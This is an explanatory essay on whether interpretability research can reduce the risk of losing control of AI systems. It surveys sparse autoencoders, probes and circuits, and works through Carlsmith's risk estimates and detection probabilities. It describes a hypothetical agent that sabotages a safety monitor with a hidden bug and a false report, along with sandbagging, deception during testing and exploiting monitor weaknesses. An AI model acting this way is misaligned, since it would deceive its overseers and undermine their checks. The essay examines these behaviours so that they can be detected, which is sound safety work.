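# Whether research into the internals of AI systems can lower the risk of losing control of them

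## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it is motivated by safety, in the hope that seeing how a model arrives at what it does will let researchers catch dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. Researchers disagree about how much this can achieve. The question is whether interpretability makes people less likely to lose control of AI systems, and by how much.

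Losing control of an AI system, or control failure, means here that a system capable of serious harm pursues ends its developers did not intend and they cannot correct it in time. The researchers interviewed in IST's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter of the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly define loss of control as the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the outcome. Misalignment, a model's tendency to act on aims or habits its developers did not intend, is broader and often milder. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, but its developer can notice the flattery and retrain it.

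Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a model that runs code and carries out long tasks with little supervision) for safety research. It asks the agent to build a monitor that will watch the next, stronger model for misconduct. But the agent picked up an unintended aim in training, and a working monitor would interfere with that aim. So the agent leaves a small bug in the scoring script, spends four days on an approach it had reason to expect would fail, and reports a weak monitor as a good one. A reviewer sees only ordinary research mistakes. The company installs the monitor and, trusting it, gives the next model more freedom than it otherwise would. If that model misbehaves, the company finds out too late.

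Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, calls this possibility diffuse sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor work across many tasks. Its examples include buggy code, fake data and slow experiments. Each act is easy, but it would be hard for a model to do this often enough to matter while looking no clumsier than it does in its other work. Partly for that reason, Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to have any such tendency, though it conceded that low-level sandbagging might not require written reasoning and might look like innocent error.

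AI agents already do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against faults such as deception, and the best of these beat the one-shot ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Bad work in such research is hard to spot. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert sabotage some projects, and human auditors with the full record did little better than chance at identifying which ones.

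Control failure, as defined here, does not include honest error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could mislead people catastrophically without sabotage, because the mistakes are hard to see and many of them share a cause. A reviewer reading the output may have no way to tell such mistakes from a control failure.

### Why trained models are opaque

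An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the subject, gives the example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* of a food delivery app that lets customers add a tip because a programmer put that in. Developers of a language model instead choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs score well. Nobody chooses what those numbers end up computing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can build a model without understanding the mechanisms behind its abilities, and almost always do.

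A network can learn a strange method for solving a problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, a tool of signal processing. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

The developer has every weight in a file and can watch every calculation, but has no account of what the calculations mean. Correct answers don't provide one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models can give the same output on every test while one relies on a sound general method and the other on a shortcut that will break.

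### What researchers can read and change

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the model adds to these numbers before passing them on. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, whereas the activations depend on the text. For example, "Dallas" in a question produces one list at the first layer, an altered one at the second, and so on.

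The natural first move is to study single neurons, the individual units that produce these numbers. It mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. (Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large models, since muddled neurons can arise in other ways.) Researchers therefore look for features, patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. In the simplest picture a feature is a direction, a fixed mixture of the numbers. If *h* is the list of activations for a token, then

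*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. A "Texas" feature would have a large α when the text concerns Texas. There are known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat the picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to find such features without anyone specifying them in advance. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and is trained to reconstruct the original list from them. People, or another AI model, then read the texts that activate each feature and label it. An earlier example of a feature stood for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. He suspects that even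 a small model holds a billion concepts or more, in which case most have yet to be found.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, gathers examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the model's activations. Early probes detected grammatical features, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

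Researchers have to intervene in a model's computation to find out which features it uses. One way is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and watching what changes. Anthropic once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then mentioned the bridge in conversations about other things.

Circuits are the chains of features that produce an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the model first worked out Texas or had memorised the sentence. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features and traced how those features influenced one another. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital"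 led to "Austin", though the model also used some shortcut reasoning.

Because the stand-in only imitates the real model, they then tested the real one. Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from the same question asked about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the middle step to reach its answer. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a way to label such diagrams automatically, traces the question through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Steering the group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 53 per cent and gave "Oklahoma" 22 per cent.

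These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those they saw only a fraction of the mechanism. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the plain-language companion to that paper. The agent in the sabotage example might read and write many thousands of words in a day.

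Research into the internals of AI systems has become prominent only recently, but it goes back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks spread concepts over many units. From about 2014, researchers looking inside image models found edge detectors, then neurons for wheels and cars. Chris Olah, first at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic, built on such findings with a programme of tracing circuits. Probing was popular among language researchers between 2016 and 2019. Olah's group and others moved on to language models from 2021, and by 2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of weights. Work that tests causes inside the network is now commonly called "mechanistic interpretability", a name that covers several research communities that had often worked separately.

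### Internal and behavioural evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from what a model says and does, including its written reasoning. Internal evidence comes from its activations or weights. The two can disagree even without deception. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it runs two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one. Anthropic suspects that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's explanation of its own reasoning is behavioural evidence and has to be checked like any other behaviour.

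Behavioural safety tests are a weaker check on a model that might deceive, because a misaligned model that can detect a test and acts to avoid retraining can pass just as a sound model does. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is misaligned in this way, that sound models always pass, and that deceptive models pass 95 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the developer's estimate only to about 0.95 per cent. Passing an internal test that catches half of deceptive models, with no false alarms, would lower it from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A test is informative to the extent that the two kinds of model perform differently on it, and deception removes the difference in behaviour. Amodei compares behavioural testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, because how they answer may be informative but nobody would rely on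 it.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows this limit. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety work. They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. The result is reassuring about crude or frequent sabotage, but Souly and colleagues accept that a model which acts only when confident of escaping notice could have passed.

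Behavioural evidence is weaker the better a model can deceive. Anthropic argues that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not have kept up a deception across millions of conversations without some slip. That seems reasonable for those models, but the argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic relied on it less for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than previous ones.

Internal evidence only partly avoids the problem. In principle, a probe could detect that the sabotaging agent was deliberately underperforming as it wrote an innocent-looking bug. But the probe must have learned the right pattern, and finding nothing is weak evidence if the tool covers only a small part of what the model computes. The 50 per cent in the example above was made up, and the figure for real faults that nobody planted is unknown.

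### What "tractable" means, and the three links

A problem is tractable if extra effort yields measurable progress within the time available. Labelling thirty million features is an achievement, but the count does not measure what share of dangerous models a test would catch. Sharkey and colleagues set a more useful standard, counting a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. A detection rate, the share of faulty models or faulty actions that a test flags, fits this standard. Researchers can get one by planting a fault and seeing who finds it.

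Whether the problem is tractable also depends on how much time is available. In April 2025, Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would be able to reliably diagnose even very advanced models. He also thought that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses were right, reliable diagnosis would come years after the systems that most need it. Steady progress would then be enough to make the problem tractable only if partial results are useful along the way, which Amodei believes they are.

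This research lowers the risk only if it yields understanding, the understanding exposes faults or prevents them, and someone acts on what is found. In the sabotage example, researchers would first have to learn what deliberate underperformance looks like in that agent's activations. A monitor built on this knowledge would then have to flag the spoiled experiments without raising so many false alarms that the real ones were missed. Finally, the company would have to stop the agent, redo the work and fix or withdraw the model, perhaps with a launch date approaching. Understanding could also help earlier, by showing which part of the training produced the unwanted aim, so that developers could change it before the agent went to work. Most effort so far has gone into gaining understanding. Barez and colleagues find that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this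 assumption is largely untested.

The links also separate the risk from people's estimate of it. Testing a model does not alter it. A clean result may rightly lower the developer's estimate, and a detected fault should raise it, but the risk falls only if somebody retrains the model, restricts it or withholds it. If the test misses most faults and the reassured developer gives the model more authority, the risk rises even though the estimate has fallen.

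## How estimates of control failure are built, and which terms understanding could change

Because there are no past catastrophic control failures to count, researchers estimate the chance of one with a risk model. They break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each and combine the results, much as engineers do for nuclear plants. The steps are more useful than the total for judging interpretability. Anyone who thinks the research lowers the risk should be able to say which step it makes less likely, and roughly by how much.

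### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith built one of the most widely discussed models of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objective might try to get more of it than its developers intended. Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

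| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
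| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 per cent and thought it should be a percentage point or two higher to account for scenarios the premises leave out. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent, but announced the change without new figures for the premises.

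In this reference, control failure comes earlier in the chain than existential catastrophe. A system that did a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) before anyone could correct it would count. Carlsmith's first four premises together imply about a 14 per cent chance of such a failure by 2070, though he does not calculate this figure himself.

These estimates are very uncertain. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40, and the central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on mood. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. A panel of experienced forecasters went through the premises in 2023 and gave a higher probability than Carlsmith that alignment would be hard (58 per cent against 40). But their overall estimate was only 1 per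 cent, because they thought it much less likely that failures would be so damaging or grow until they could not be corrected.

Carlsmith lists several problems with multiplying the probabilities of premises. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. As a check, Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is mildly reassuring at best, since the same person chose both sets of numbers with the same result in mind.

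### Where understanding enters the chain

Interpretability has little effect on whether powerful systems become possible, since developers already build models they do not understand. It also does not bear on whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe, which depends mostly on what is valuable. The incentives to build powerful systems come from their usefulness, and Carlsmith thinks companies could probably sell a system that nobody can explain.

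Understanding could most plausibly change the premise about the difficulty of alignment, which compares safe systems with unsafe ones. Safe systems would be easier to build if developers could trace an unwanted aim to the training that produced it. Being able to see such an aim before release would also make unsafe systems look less attractive.

Carlsmith's reasons for choosing 40 per cent suggest how much better understanding could change the estimate. He expected it to be very hard to make a system safe in every situation it could meet, especially if developers select systems for performance without understanding their objectives. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets, and Carlsmith thought training against visible power-seeking might achieve a good deal of that. Ordinary testing should reveal many of the remaining problems, provided the system is not actively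 deceiving its testers. Interpretability would therefore have to deal largely with successful deception. It would also have to deal with recklessness, since companies might overrate their ability to control a profitable system, or release it knowing the danger because a competitor is about to release one. Interpretability may correct overconfidence, but it would not by itself reduce the pressure to compete.

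Understanding could also matter after deployment. Carlsmith thought trillion-dollar failures were avoidable mainly because smaller ones would probably come first and serve as warnings. Evidence from the system's internals might show that one of these smaller failures came from an unintended aim, when the company would prefer to call it a bug. A misaligned system might also behave well for a long time after release, until seeking power became worth the risk of detection. A monitor that reads activations could in principle catch it before then, making the failure less likely to grow past correction. These benefits depend heavily on how institutions respond, so it seems safer to give them less weight than the effect on alignment itself.

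Suppose, purely for illustration, that better understanding cut the alignment premise from 40 to 30 per cent and left the others alone:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.039

The total falls from 5.1 to 3.9 per cent. The model multiplies its premises, so cutting any one of them by a quarter cuts the total by a quarter. On an estimate of 10 per cent, the same cut would lower the total by 2.5 points. A fall of 1.2 points is much smaller than the changes in Carlsmith's own central estimate, so nobody could confirm the benefit by asking for a new total after the research, and they would have to study the premise directly.

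The calculation also assumes that the probabilities of the later premises stay the same, which they may not. On Carlsmith's figures, catastrophe follows about 25 per cent of the time once alignment has proved hard. If the new tools solve only the milder cases, which would have ended in catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, the remaining cases lead to catastrophe about 30 per cent of the time, and the total risk falls only to 4.6 per cent. Research often solves easy cases first. If it does so here, it will reduce the risk by less than the simple multiplication suggests.

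Even excellent tools might not bring the probability of the alignment premise close to zero. Engineers make bridges and rockets reliable partly by designing them from physical principles, and Carlsmith regarded the lack of anything similar for trained models as a serious handicap. But he wrote that mechanistic understanding "isn't the fundamental issue", because people might still fail to predict an agent much more sophisticated than they are. He also left open how much of the safety of other technologies came from principled understanding and how much from trial and error. If most of it came from trial and error, the probability of the premise could fall without much help from interpretability.

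Four years later, Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* counted opacity as one of five difficulties that aggravate a more basic problem. Developers cannot safely test whether a system would turn down a real chance to take control, because the test would have to offer it that chance. They must infer the answer from situations where failure is harmless. Seeing how the system reaches its decisions would help with that inference, but so would extensive behavioural experiments. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such experiments, noting that people understand one another mostly from behaviour and that researchers can run far more controlled experiments on an AI than on a person. As behavioural testing improves, it leaves fewer faults for researchers to find using internal evidence.

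### Three routes to safety, and a race

Carlsmith's chain has no separate term for safety research, so a user has to guess how the research would change the probability of a premise and enter a new number. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to include the research in the model itself. The project extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk and turned it into a software network, in which each node is a hypothesis and each arrow is an influence. A user can enter probabilities and see how they affect the likelihood of several kinds of catastrophe.

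The network centres on high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or quickly learn to. According to *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, one of the project's posts, such machines end up misaligned only if three things are true: somebody builds them, people cannot correct course as they go, and nobody has found a way to align them in advance. In symbols,

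P(misaligned) = P(built) × P(no correction, given built) × P(not aligned in advance, given both)

There are therefore three routes to safety: not building the machines, correcting them as problems appear, and aligning them beforehand. Any one route is enough if it succeeds completely.

Course correction is easy if AI systems accept it. If they resist, people have to notice the misbehaviour and stop it, which is harder if the systems are deceptive or their abilities are growing quickly. The project allows for one other way to correct course, in which early AI systems speed up safety research more than capabilities.

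The project modelled research done in advance as a race. Its software compares the year in which the research would be good enough with the year in which high-level machine intelligence arrives. The team worked this out in most detail for iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train AI systems with the help of teams of earlier, trusted ones. More investment can bring the research date forward, and so can a "fire alarm", a recognised sign that high-level machine intelligence is close. In this part of the model, even a very good method fails if it arrives late. A method that arrives in time must also be affordable to train and run, keep working as the systems' abilities grow, and aim at the right objective.

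Interpretability, which the team called transparency research, did not fit this scheme. The team had given each research programme its own path from success to safety, but interpretability is closer to a tool that several programmes share. A developer might use it to steer training away from deception or to inspect a finished model, and a supervisor might use it to judge how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Progress in interpretability would change several programmes' odds of success at once, which a set of largely separate paths cannot represent. The team also found it hard to say what a partial success would be worth, for this and other kinds of research, and described their treatment of safety research as unfinished.

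Interpretability does have a place in the part of the model described in *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*. That part considers the possibility that training produces a system with its own objective, which matches the developers' objective in training but departs from it elsewhere. This ends badly only if training produces such a system, the match breaks down outside training, the mismatch is serious, and nobody stops the deployment. Interpretability could help prevent the kind of mismatch in which the system deceives its developers, and could help people spot an unsafe system before they deploy it.

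Overseers can stop a deployment only if they know the system is unsafe and coordinate to hold it back. Better detection therefore doesn't help if there is no chance of coordination, and helps little if the chance is small. The post also allows that the tools could make overseers more likely to miss the danger, because a deceptive system might exploit the tools' weaknesses.

The team acknowledged that the logic of their failure scenarios was more binary than they thought justified. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some advanced systems are aligned and others are not. The three routes are similarly rigid, which makes them awkward to apply to interpretability. The most likely outcome there is probably a tool that catches some faults and misses others, and ordinary probability handles that case better.

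### What a passed test is worth

All the figures from here on are invented. They show how the quantities depend on one another.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious fault. The prior, the chance that a given model is faulty before anyone tests it, is 10 per cent. A behavioural test catches 60 per cent of the faulty models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the sound ones. That leaves 40 faulty and 855 sound models that pass, so the chance that a passing model is faulty is 40 in 895, or about 4.5 per cent. In general, with prior *p*, detection rate *s* and false alarm rate *f*,

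P(faulty, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The developer then runs a second test, based on internal evidence, on the 895 models that passed the first. It has the same false alarm rate, so about 812 of the sound models pass again. If it catches half of the faulty models that the behavioural test missed, 20 remain, and the chance of a fault in a model that has passed both tests is 2.4 per cent. If it catches only a tenth of them, 36 remain and the chance is 4.2 per cent. That is close to the 4.5 per cent chance after the first test alone, so the developer learns almost nothing from the second pass.

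Suppose the internal test catches 50 of the original 100 faulty models. If its misses are unrelated to those of the behavioural test, it should catch about 30 of the 60 models that the behavioural test caught and 20 of the 40 that it missed. If the two tests tend to fail on the same models, it might instead catch 46 of the 60 and only 4 of the 40. A researcher could truthfully report a detection rate of 50 per cent in either case, but the developer needs to know the rate among models that have already passed every other check.

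Misses by probes and behavioural tests are quite likely to be correlated. Researchers will mostly train probes on faults that somebody noticed in a model's behaviour, so the probes may be good at finding faults that behavioural tests find anyway. Also, a model that recognises a test and behaves well throughout may show no internal activity resembling what the probe learned to detect. The two methods may still miss different faults, but someone has to measure whether they do.

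False alarms also matter, because when most flags are wrong, a company that delayed a launch for each one would soon look for reasons to ignore them. If the internal test catches half of the remaining faults, it flags 20 faulty models and about 43 sound ones, so roughly one flag in three is correct. If it catches a tenth, it flags 4 faulty models and the same 43 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct.

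### When retraining hides the fault

The obvious response to a flag is to retrain the model until it passes. Retraining may remove the fault, or it may leave the fault in place and change only whatever the test was detecting. Call the chance of the latter *h*. If the developer retrains every flagged model and then releases all of them, the share that is still faulty is

*p*[(1 − *s*) + *sh*]

The term 1 − *s* stands for faults that the test missed, and *sh* for faults that it caught and the retraining then hid. The formula assumes that retraining a sound model after a false alarm does no harm. With a prior of 10 per cent and a test that detects 80 per cent of faults, 2 per cent of the released models are faulty if retraining always removes the fault. If retraining hides a quarter of the flagged faults, the figure is 4 per cent. If it hides all of them, the figure is 10 per cent, the same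 as without testing.

In that last case, every model now passes the test. A developer who assumes the retraining removed the faults will estimate the risk at 2 per cent when it is 10 per cent. A high detection rate makes this worse in one respect, because more faults then go through retraining that may hide them.

Repetition does not solve the problem. Suppose each round of retraining has a 30 per cent chance of removing the fault, a 10 per cent chance of hiding it and a 60 per cent chance of leaving it detectable, and the developer keeps going until the model passes. In every round removal is three times as likely as hiding, so in the end a quarter of the flagged faults are hidden. If *a* is the chance of removal per round and *b* the chance of hiding,

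*h* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

More patience does not change this ratio, but a better repair method could improve it, for example by changing the training data that caused the fault instead of penalising the signal that revealed it.

A developer can also hold one test back and never retrain against it. In the example where *h* is a quarter, 40 of the 1,000 released models are faulty. If a held-back test caught half of these and the developer withdrew them, 20 would remain. If the developer retrained against that test too, the same problem would return. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which defends a trial-and-error approach with several safeguards called bumpers, acknowledges that using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. Its author nevertheless expected that about half a dozen bumpers could be set up so that no model of the relevant ability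 would subvert all of them at once. That expectation depends on the bumpers' misses not being too strongly correlated. Experiments are needed to determine how large *h* is for real models under real training pressure.

### From detection to a lower risk

A rough formula connects all this to the total. Let *R* be the risk of control failure without the research, and *R′* the risk with it:

*R′* = *R*(1 − share of risk from hidden faults × extra detection × chance of an effective response)

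Hidden faults are those that would get past behavioural checks. Extra detection is the share of them that internal evidence catches, which was a half or a tenth in the example of the two tests. An effective response means the company repairs, restricts or withholds the model in time, so retraining that only hides the fault does not count. Strictly, each factor should be an average weighted by how dangerous the faults are, since a test that catches many trivial faults but misses the worst ones barely lowers the risk.

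| | Modest case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk from hidden faults | 40% | 70% |
| Extra detection | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of an effective response | 50% | 80% |
| Proportion of the risk removed | 2% | 28% |
| Risk, starting from 10% | 9.8% | 7.2% |

None of the values in either column is unreasonable. With the optimistic values, interpretability would remove more than a quarter of the risk, which few safety measures could promise, while with the modest values its benefit would be hard to distinguish from nothing. Two people could therefore accept the same formula and reach very different views of interpretability by disagreeing moderately about three numbers.

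Each factor also limits how much improving the others can help. Even with perfect detection, the modest case would remove only 20 per cent of the risk, because most of the risk comes from other causes and the company responds well only half the time. Someone who accepted the modest figures might do better to work on the company's response than on the tools. The time limit from the MTAIR project's race can also lower the estimated benefit. If there is only an even chance that the tools are ready before the systems that need them, the expected reduction in the optimistic case halves to 14 per cent, which leaves a risk of 8.6 per cent.

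The formula leaves out two effects. Understanding might help developers avoid creating faults, which would lower *R* and make the benefit larger than the table shows. But a company that trusts its new tools may deploy AI more widely or supervise it less. If this extra exposure multiplies the remaining risk by *g*, the research does net harm when *g* exceeds 1 divided by the share of the risk that is left. A 39 per cent rise in exposure would cancel the gain in the optimistic case, and a rise of just over 2 per cent would cancel it in the modest case.

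In some of its own assessments, Anthropic now breaks the risk into factors in a broadly similar way. Such a breakdown gives critics something specific to dispute, but it does not make the inputs less uncertain.

### Why good research can raise the estimate

In a 2025 essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith separates the technical facts of the problem, such as whether a given kind of training tends to produce deceptive systems, from how competently people respond to them. The chance of failure is then a weighted sum over the forms the problem might take:

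P(failure) = Σ P(form of the problem) × P(failure, given that form)

Research can change what people believe about the problem and how well they cope with it, but not which form of the problem they face. Carlsmith names three abilities that matter for coping: safety progress (developing more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (tracking how dangerous a development is), and capability restraint (holding back when necessary).

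Carlsmith pictures an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is staying put until the way is clear. Interpretability could act as a heat lamp, removing some of the danger, if it leads to a training method that prevents deception. If it only detects deception, it is a flashlight, and the explorers are safer only if they stop or go around the slime. Carlsmith wrote a separate essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic.

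A rule of probability makes the difference between a risk and an estimate of it precise. The estimate before a test must equal the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a model that has passed the behavioural test has a 4.5 per cent chance of a fault, and is then given the better internal test, which catches half of the faults the first test missed. The model has a 93 per cent chance of passing, which would lower the estimate to 2.4 per cent, and a 7 per cent chance of being flagged, which would raise it to about 32 per cent. The weighted average is still 4.5 per cent, so a developer who expects a test to lower the estimate on average is mistaken.

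The test can still lower the risk on average if the developer acts on the results. Of the 895 models that passed the behavioural test, 40 are faulty. All 40 go out if the developer releases every model, but only 20 do if it withholds those that the internal test flags. The test results and the estimates are the same in both cases.

A higher estimate may therefore be a sign that the research is working. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent in about a year, but this was a change in one person's judgement and does not show that safety research doubled the danger. Similarly, a finding that deceptive models are more common than people thought should raise everyone's estimate, but it also gives them a new chance to respond.

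The estimate can even rise while the risk falls. The developer in the earlier example, whose test catches 80 per cent of faults and who assumes that retraining always removes them, puts the share of faulty models at 2 per cent. Interpretability researchers then show that the retraining has been hiding a quarter of the flagged faults, so the true share was 4 per cent all along, and the estimate doubles. The developer switches to a method that hides only a tenth of flagged faults, which lowers the share to 2.8 per cent. Overall, the estimate has risen by 0.8 of a percentage point and the risk has fallen by 1.2 points.

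## The view that reading internals can become a reliable safety test

Some researchers hope to understand AI models almost completely, well enough to build a safety test that even a deceptive model would fail. The best-known advocates are Amodei and his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. They argue that developers who do not know how a model works cannot predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, so they cannot rule out that it will do harm. Amodei makes a similar argument about misuse. People keep finding new ways to trick models into giving out dangerous information, and developers usually learn of each trick only when somebody finds it. He argues that someone who could see what a model knows might be able to block such tricks systematically.

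In *Interpretability*, a 2021 brief for researchers seeking grants, Olah separates the safety problems that developers can anticipate from those they cannot. Testing and human feedback should deal with the anticipated problems. In ordinary software, engineers catch many of the unanticipated ones by reading the code, but nobody can read a neural network that way by default. The extreme case is a model that deliberately behaves well only during training, which no amount of testing during training would reveal.

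Amodei thinks this helps explain why people disagree so sharply about deception. In April 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitfully. People had only theoretical arguments to rely on, which some found compelling and others laughable.

On this view, the research can be useful even if it only partly succeeds. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Olah described a range of outcomes, from most to least successful. At best, people understand everything in a powerful system. Failing that, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the system is manipulating them, or catch some problems with some probability. Even if they could not rely on catching problems in the final system,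 society would learn how common such problems are from the ones caught in earlier systems.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Even the first step is hard, because neurons turn out to be the wrong parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a small language model, reports that one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

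Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make a network very hard to audit. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor can reasonably suspect bias. But Olah asks what the auditor should conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

A toy example shows how superposition, the usual explanation, can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts: Texas, jazz and sarcasm. It can give each concept a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

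Texas = (1, 0)  jazz = (−0.5, 0.87)  sarcasm = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts now affect the first neuron, so its value alone is ambiguous. The next layer can still recover the concepts by measuring how far the activations point in each direction and ignoring negative readings. If only Texas is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which leaves Texas. If Texas and jazz are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer recovers both concepts, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the information is lost. The method works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

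Bricken and colleagues tried the simpler approach of training models in which each neuron represents one concept, and concluded that it would not work for language models. They imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains one of four equally likely concepts, and each concept determines the next word. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model is certain of the word a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two concepts, even though this model has no superposition. Other researchers are still working on more readable designs, and Barez and colleagues describe several of them.

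### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

The alternative is to train an ordinary model and separate its concepts afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does this in two stages. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, setting any negative values to zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training adjusts both stages to minimise the average of

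‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + |*z*₃| + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose λ to set the weight of this second penalty.

In the toy example, the activations (1, 0) could come from one unit of Texas, or from two units of Texas and one each of jazz and sarcasm, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both combinations reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training selects Texas alone. The autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as the strengths, and it does so without anyone specifying the concepts in advance.

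The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. For a single feature whose true strength is 1, the training objective is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest when *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

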